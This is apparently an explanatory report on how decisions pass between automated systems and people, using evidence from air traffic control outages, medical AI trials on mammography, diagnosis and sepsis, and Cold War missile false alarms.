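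The shutdown protected lives, because no controller had to work from a false flight plan. But it was a crude form of abstention, because the software had good reason to doubt only one plan and handed all of them to people. If it had set that plan aside and continued with the others, one person would have spent a few minutes on it. The backup failed along with the main system, so it was no more use than a monitor that errs whenever the model does.

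Something similar happened in the United States on 13 November 2026, when excessive traffic overwhelmed old equipment in the FAA's telecommunications network. The fault disrupted data at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. AI did not cause the fault, and Air Space Intelligence said that SMART was not involved, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

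Stopping departures is the closest thing air traffic control has to a safe default. It protects everyone still on the ground, but about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air when a network failure grounded flights nationwide. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and that controllers and pilots used them to land those aircraft safely. The safety of those aircraft depended on having enough people and working equipment to handle the traffic.

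### Traffic beyond manual capacity

Automation can let controllers handle more traffic than they could manage without it. Airlines then schedule flights to fill the extra capacity. If the automation fails, controllers have to handle a volume of traffic that they would never have accepted without it.

Suppose a controller can handle m aircraft in her sector without automation and n with it, and each aircraft takes a time T to cross. If the automation fails when the sector is full, and neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending more, she has too many aircraft for a time

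t = T × (1 − m/n)

This assumes that the aircraft are spread evenly along their routes. If she can handle 15 aircraft alone and crossing takes 10 minutes, she is overloaded for 2.5 minutes when the automation allows 20 aircraft and for 5 minutes when it allows 30. Both periods are long enough for a conflict to develop. The neighbouring controllers also have to hold the aircraft they would have sent her, which adds to their work.

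The difficulty grows faster than the number of aircraft, because any two of them could conflict. With n aircraft, a controller has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. That is 105 pairs for 15 aircraft, 190 for 20 and 435 for 30, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In most pairs the aircraft are too far apart to need attention, but a controller who has just lost her conflict alerts has to work out which pairs need it.

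SMART could reduce or increase this risk. If it spreads the same flights more evenly, controllers will face lower traffic peaks and have more margin when something fails. But the FAA lists greater airspace capacity among the aims of the new systems and wants to use airspace that is now empty. If airlines fill that capacity, the margin will shrink again. Duffy has promised not to replace controllers, but the same number of controllers could still be responsible for much more traffic.

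About 11,000 fully certified controllers were at work in April 2026, below the target of 12,563 in the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. The FAA plans to hire 2,200 trainees in the 2026 financial year and to raise that number by at least 100 in each of the next two years. Many will leave before they qualify, and the FAA expects to have only 11,312 certified controllers by the end of 2028. About 4,000 other controllers are in training, and the FAA intends to count them towards a facility's staffing because many already do some of the work.

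The size of the shortage also depends on the FAA's assumptions. The agency recently lowered the factor that allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic, from 2.14 to 1.87. If the rest of the calculation stayed the same, this would cut the staffing target by about 13 per cent. The FAA says the new factor is more accurate, and argues that better scheduling could close the gap by raising the time each controller spends directing traffic from about 4 hours to more than 5 in an 8-hour shift. That would help on an ordinary day but leave fewer rested controllers in reserve for a failure.

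One way to protect the margin is to set traffic limits according to what controllers can handle when their tools fail. Regulators can limit traffic, as the FAA did for a different reason at Reagan National Airport in Washington. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near the airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the FAA cut the limit from 36 arrivals an hour to 26. It raised the limit to 30 a year later, after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that a National Academies committee has since recommended spreading flights more evenly through each hour, to avoid peaks that overload controllers. The committee also wants a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before Congress allows more flights.

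Limits like these cost airlines money every day, while the failures they guard against are rare. The FAA acknowledges a similar trade-off in its workforce plan. When a facility has too few controllers, the agency can reduce traffic, order overtime or do both. Overtime rose from 1.7 per cent of working time in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2025, and the FAA warns that this leads to fatigue and burnout. In a sudden failure, overtime comes too late, and cutting departures does not help the aircraft already in the air.

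## What have medical trials shown about handoffs to doctors?

Researchers can test handoffs in medicine in ways that would be too dangerous with airliners. A mammogram can wait a few days for a second reader, and biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right. Some trials have therefore randomly assigned patients to different ways of dividing the work, and others have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. All the systems described below use machine learning, except for a fictitious one that researchers used to mislead radiologists.

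### A rule for choosing between model and clinician

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system for diagnostic models that hospitals cannot alter because of regulation or the manufacturer's property rights. It uses only the model's confidence score for each image to decide whether to accept the model's answer or send the image to clinicians, who read it in the usual way without AI.

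To train it, the researchers need records with the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the truth, established by a biopsy or laboratory test. CoDoC compares the model with the clinicians at each level of the score and chooses the rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The designer sets λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm.

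Suppose the records cover 100 women with cancer and 9,900 without. Ten of the women with cancer and 200 of those without score just below the model's threshold for reporting cancer, so the model would clear them all. If clinicians would detect 6 of those 10 cancers and wrongly recall 20 of the 200 healthy women for more tests, handing this range of scores to clinicians raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lowers specificity by about 0.2. With λ at 0.5, CoDoC hands these cases to clinicians.

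Cancers are rare in screening, so many cut-offs can look equally good on the training records. CoDoC smooths the frequencies before comparing them, so that one odd case does not determine where a boundary falls.

The main test used old records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had cancer. At these centres, two readers normally interpret each scan, and a third opinion can settle a disagreement.

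| Who decides | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with the usual procedure, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3 | 96.9 |
| CoDoC with the usual procedure, set to find more cancers | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4 | 96.5 |

The third row shows the best result, which cut the clinicians' work by two thirds and improved slightly on both measures. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false positives at 25 per cent, although the rounded figures in the table give about 21 per cent.

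With the setting in the fourth row, CoDoC finds about 14 more cancers than the usual procedure but recalls about 250 more healthy women. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse because their test tolerated a loss of up to 5 percentage points. The setting in the last row takes only 15 per cent of one reader's time. The researchers call it more accurate than double reading, but it would miss about 13 more cancers.

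CoDoC also depends on a suitable score from the AI. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial tuberculosis detectors. For the other two, no rule based on the score could have made a significant improvement, presumably because the scores did not distinguish the images on which clinicians did better.

Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, described the settings it explored as "hypothetical". *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system of the same kind, for staging liver scarring. The system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7 to 92.0 per cent, but it was also tested on test sets rather than in a clinic.

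### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden used real screening to test a different way of sorting scans (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to look at the images before displaying the marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

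Almost 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
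|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with almost no increase in false positives. This is strong evidence that the procedure as a whole works for screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it.

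The result on interval cancers is weaker than some headlines suggested. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to test whether the new procedure was at most 20 per cent worse, and it established that, but not that fewer women develop cancer between screenings.

The sensitivity figure also needs careful interpretation. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82). Random assignment should have put about the same number of tumours in each group. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval. If missed at screening, most of the extra tumours would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Early treatment may save some of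 these women, but other tumours might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell how many tumours are of each kind.

MASAI has a more basic limit as evidence about handoffs, because a radiologist read every scan. Transpara determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The trial therefore could not measure how many cancers a machine would miss if no radiologist read the low-risk scans.

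The trial also changed two things at once, the number of readers and the information they had. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". They wanted readers to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. This uses people's tendency to follow a machine, which helps as long as the score is right. No group had the sorting without the scores, so nobody can tell which change produced the extra detections.

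The program labelled 1.2 per cent of scans as extremely high risk. The radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. If they had recalled them all, false positives would have risen sharply.

Sorting works less well for interval cancers, which matter most here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI and a newer one on old scans. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. With the newer version, the figures were 93.5 and 44.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them all.

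MASAI did include one clear handoff from machine to people. When the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 368 scans, the scan went to ordinary double reading. Screening can handle such failures easily because they are rare and the readings aren't urgent.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus an AI program found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the trial's margin, and so did the program alone. In the Korean trial AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review calculates an average for the three trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

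*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* evaluates a handoff in the opposite direction at German screening centres. If a radiologist clears a scan that the program has rated highly suspicious, an alert prompts her to look again. She forms her own opinion before the alert appears, which protects its independence. This "safety net" led to 204 cancer diagnoses among about 260,000 women whose scans were read with AI. But radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the program, so the comparison with scans read without it is less reliable than a randomised one.

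### Radiologists who see a wrong rating

Radiologists in the MASAI trial benefited from an AI program that was usually right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when such a program is wrong. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated a set of mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

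| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the "AI" was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the software's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that assessed its readers only on cases where the software was right would not learn which of them could catch its errors.

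The experiment probably overstates the effect of the advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not read any mammograms without the advice, and the 12 scans may have been hard to rate even without it. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because the radiologist may be off by one step on the scale.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a British experiment, published in July 2026, in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 was 71 per cent without the program and 39 per cent with it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment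 and reports that the readers worked in the national screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the cancers without a mark, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the program than without it (0.44 times per second compared with 0.47), and for slightly less time. These differences fit the idea that readers search less carefully where the program has found nothing, but they are small and would hardly explain a loss of 32 points by themselves.

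This affects any calculation that relies on the doctor to catch what the program misses. Suppose a program misses 10 of 100 cancers. If the doctor detects 71 per cent of those 10, about 3 go undetected. If the doctor detects only 39 per cent because the program has not flagged them, about 6 go undetected. In the cost rule, the doctor's chance of error therefore roughly doubles for the cancers the program misses.

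False alarms did not have the same effect. The program wrongly marked the scans of 14 healthy women, and readers cleared these women 39 per cent of the time with the program and 21 per cent without it. One reason may be that each mark came with a score, and a low score can reassure a reader more than no information. On one normal scan, the program's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. But the readers always worked without AI first, so practice may explain part of the change.

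The researchers concluded that manufacturers should prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But they found that scans with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for scans with none, so a program that marked everything doubtful would use up much of the time it was meant to save.

### Physicians with a chatbot

Radiologists respond to a mark or a number, but a language model also gives an argument, which could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's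 recommendations and ordinary references.

Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors in three of the six. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

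These averages include the three cases with good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, although they did not have to.

Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, far more than a physician would expect from a current model. The trial therefore measures how people handle errors, and its results cannot be used to predict how much harm a real system would do. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether occasional bad advice is worse than no advice.

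A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour depended on the average accuracy rating the recommendation received from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a 95 per cent range of 1.4 to 13.9.

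The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that most attempts to help people by showing them the machine's confidence had no clear effect. This attempt may have worked because the warning came from other models and pointed to particular cases. The researchers had also planted the errors themselves, so the three monitoring models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In a hospital, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and the monitoring models may well make them too, in which case the light would be green despite the error.

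### Benefits in ordinary care

The trials with planted errors do not measure what a doctor gains when the machine is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians apparently passed over good advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it also makes the doctor and the model together perform worse than the better of the two would alone.

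A newer simulation, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had more favourable results. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65 per cent) and in 105 of 140 with it (75 per cent). The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a wide range of 2.7 to 22.6.

The largest test in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to review the electronic record at set points in a visit, such as when the clinician entered a diagnosis. A green signal meant no concern, and a yellow one offered comments that the clinician could open or ignore. Only a red signal interrupted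 the visit, and the clinician had to read the comment before continuing but always made the decision.

Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better, which is unsurprising because most people who visit such clinics recover anyway. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study. The reviewers also relied on clinicians' notes, and the tool may have improved the notes as well as the care.

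AI Consult is more like the German safety net than like Transpara. The clinician acts first, and the system flags the case for a second look only if its assessment differs strongly from hers. This keeps interruptions low. The clinician also practises the whole task on every patient, so she should lose less skill than she would with a system that does part of the work for her.

### Have doctors lost skill?

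During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In randomised trials, doctors found more of them when a program marked possible growths on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit. The colonoscopy trials measured how doctors perform while the program is running, so they don't test Bainbridge's argument about how doctors perform when it is off.

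Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the introduction of AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent).

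A fall of 6 points would be serious, because patients of doctors who find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. The 95 per cent range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random, and critics have proposed other explanations.

One possible explanation for the fall is workload. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and doctors who have to work faster may find fewer growths whatever equipment they use. Another is that the patients differed. With the program running, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 per cent, which is lower than their rate before they had the program. Either the program did not help in these centres, or adenomas were rarer or harder to find in the second period. If the patients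 did differ, that would also explain part of the fall in the detection rate for colonoscopies done without AI.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, but their habits could change faster. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively when there is none, much as the British readers looked less at unmarked cancers. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. A trial to separate the two would need to assign doctors at random to work with or without the program, then test them all without it twice, some weeks apart.

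Young doctors face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. The study of experienced endoscopists could not measure this risk. The results of Dratsch and colleagues suggest that it matters, because more experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

### A sepsis alarm with too many alerts and too many misses

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying antibiotics can kill the patient. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, to calculate patients' risk of sepsis and alert staff when it was high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

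Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the hospital stays. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709, or 67 per cent of the stays with sepsis. About 88 per cent of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

Doctors had already identified most of the 843 patients, so an alert might have helped only the 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one patient for every 38 stays flagged, a ratio likely to cause alarm fatigue.

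Moving the threshold could not solve both problems, because a lower one would have caught more patients but produced even more alerts, and a higher one would have produced fewer alerts but missed more patients. The underlying weakness was that the score did not distinguish well between patients with and without sepsis. In random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis had the higher score 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Epic's own documents had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

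Hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside Epic published a large test of it. The model did well on Epic's data but not in Michigan, so a hospital would have needed to test it on its own patients to discover the problem. Epic later released a revised version, so the 2021 results describe an older model. They remain one of the clearest measurements of both missed and needless handoffs in one system.

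### Diagnosis without a doctor

In most of these systems, a doctor sees every patient. Diabetic eye screening was the first field where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let a machine make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms, and treatment works best early. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs taken by staff in an ordinary clinic.

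The program first checks whether the photographs are good enough, and staff retake them if they are not. If the program detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Photographs that remain unusable also trigger a handoff. Nobody reviews the patients the program clears, who return for another test in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, at 10 primary care sites. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The program referred 173 of them (87.4 per cent) and cleared the other 25. It also referred 65 of the 621 patients who had mild disease or none.

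Leaving the doctor out meant missing the 25 patients. This is tolerable for two reasons. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next year's test offers another chance to detect it, which is a fairly good safe default for patients who do come back. Also, many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist for their yearly check. For them, the alternative to the program is no examination, so the h in the cost rule is close to 1. The same 87 per cent would be much harder to defend in a clinic where a specialist could examine everyone.

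IDx-DR is also cautious about handoffs. It refers every patient it classifies as ill, however high its confidence, because those patients need a specialist for treatment anyway. CoDoC instead tries to predict whether a specialist would do better on a particular image. IDx-DR's dangerous errors are therefore all cases in which it clears patients who are ill without referring them.

### The FDA's line between advice and a device

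The FDA regulates medical devices, and some software counts as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
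4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Transpara, IDx-DR and the programs used in colonoscopy all analyse images, so they are devices whether or not a doctor makes the final decision. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses to a physician from written notes may fall outside the rules. If it gave the same suggestions to a patient, it would not meet the third condition.

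The fourth condition concerns handoffs. In guidance from 2022, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions, including sepsis alarms, as a device because users have too little time to review its reasoning and because of automation bias. In January 2026 it relaxed another part of that guidance. Software that gives a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, can now avoid regulation as a device if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

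This makes the doctor's review more important, and the legal test is only whether she is able to carry it out. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, access to other references and 20 hours of training in how such models fail. They were able to review the advice, but those who received flawed recommendations still did markedly worse.

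## Can people catch a false missile warning in time?

A missile launched from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, and nobody can call it back. Officials who receive a warning have to judge within that time whether it is real. None of them has ever seen a genuine warning, so they cannot know from experience what one looks like.

### From sensors to commanders

American satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the next steps. Software compares the readings with set thresholds, such as the heat of a launch or the shape of a ballistic path. It raises an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. The alert goes to command centres, including one in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other data before they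 inform the country's leaders.

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning system, also assesses whether the threat is real. If its commander thinks an attack is possible, senior officers discuss it in a "threat assessment conference". The table shows Cold War figures from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

| Source of the warning | Minutes before impact |
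|---|---|
| Satellites that detect launches | 25 to 30 |
| Early-warning radars in the far north | About 15 |
| Radars that watch for missiles from submarines near the coast | 3 to 7 |

Waiting for the northern radars to confirm a satellite warning takes 10 to 15 minutes, up to half of the time available. That can leave 15 minutes for the conference, the call to the president, the decision and the transmission of any order. Officials in the 1970s expected the president to have 3 to 7 minutes to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in the same time, leaving none for checking.

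### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. Because several centres could see it, it did not look like a local fault.

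NORAD launched ten fighters. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The missiles came from test software that simulated an attack and had somehow fed the live display. The cause was never clear, though press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that it might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

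### 1980: a faulty chip

The following year, a computer at NORAD began sending corrupted messages to other command centres. The field for the number of attacking missiles normally contained zeros, but the computer replaced some of them with twos, probably because of a faulty 46-cent chip. The table shows what happened on 3 June, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

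| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 min | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 min | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 min | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| 32 min | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 min | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had several reasons to doubt this attack. The centres' displays disagreed, and at one point the Pentagon's showed 220 missiles as already landed. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, showed no missiles. Most importantly, the displays' indicators for the radars and satellites were blank. Brown wrote that the duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

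Even so, the conference ended only after 32 minutes, by which time real missiles would have landed. Three days later the fault returned. Engineers had added a program to catch it, but the program did not immediately detect the new error, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

During one of these alarms, at three in the morning, Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant called to tell him, as Carter's national security adviser, that 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, the assistant raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski learned in a third call, a minute before he planned to wake the president, that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* date them to 3 June 1980.

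SAC began its precautions before it knew whether a warning was real, because bombers on the ground are easy targets. This was a limited safe default, since crews can shut down engines and aircraft can return. But the other side might see the preparations and respond with its own. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction, a defence official could not assure them it would not.

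### 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, recalled that the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radars detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

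Petrov used knowledge that the machine lacked, but that knowledge would not have been enough in every case. By his own account he was far from certain, and a small strike against a country's leaders might involve only a few missiles. In 1979, reasoning from the size of the attack would have led to the wrong conclusion, because the false attack was as large as a real one would have been. Checking other sensors gave the right answer in all three cases. None of the warning systems used machine learning.

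### What an alarm is worth

Because attacks are so rare, most alarms will be false even if the sensor is excellent. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

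or about 1 per cent.

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (10,000 × 10,000). About 98 per cent of attacks will still set off both sensors, so an alarm from both means an attack about 99 per cent of the time. If the sensors share faults, the second adds much less.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that an alarm from both means an attack |
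|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

The two sensors have to be almost completely independent. If even one in 100 of their false alarms is shared, an alarm from both is at most 50% likely to be real.

People can easily mistake shared information for independent confirmation. In 1979, the attack looked real because several command centres showed it, but they were all displaying the same false data. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

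The real warning system was less reliable than the one in the example. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five threat assessment conferences between 3 October 1979 and 6 June 1980, or about one every 50 days. Three followed the computer faults, one followed a radar misidentifying a falling rocket body, and one followed a Soviet training launch that briefly appeared to threaten the United States. If the daily chance of attack was the same as in the example, the chance that a conference concerned a real attack was about 1 in 20,000.

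If officials in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, they would calculate that an alarm from the single sensor in the example had about a 91 per cent chance of being real. They would be right to take the alarm more seriously than in calmer times if their estimate was sound, but if tension had led them to overestimate the danger, they would be too ready to believe a false alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time.

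### Friendly aircraft and a Patriot battery

Air defence operators have even less time to decide than people assessing a nuclear warning, and they have made fatal mistakes. The US Army's Patriot system uses written rules to classify objects on its radar by features such as speed and flight path. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

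On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought it was coming for them and fired. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, covering many kinds of anti-radiation missile rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery had poor communications with other units. The Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

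A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine missile attacks while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken 1 in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board recommended more operator involvement and a better shared picture of the airspace.

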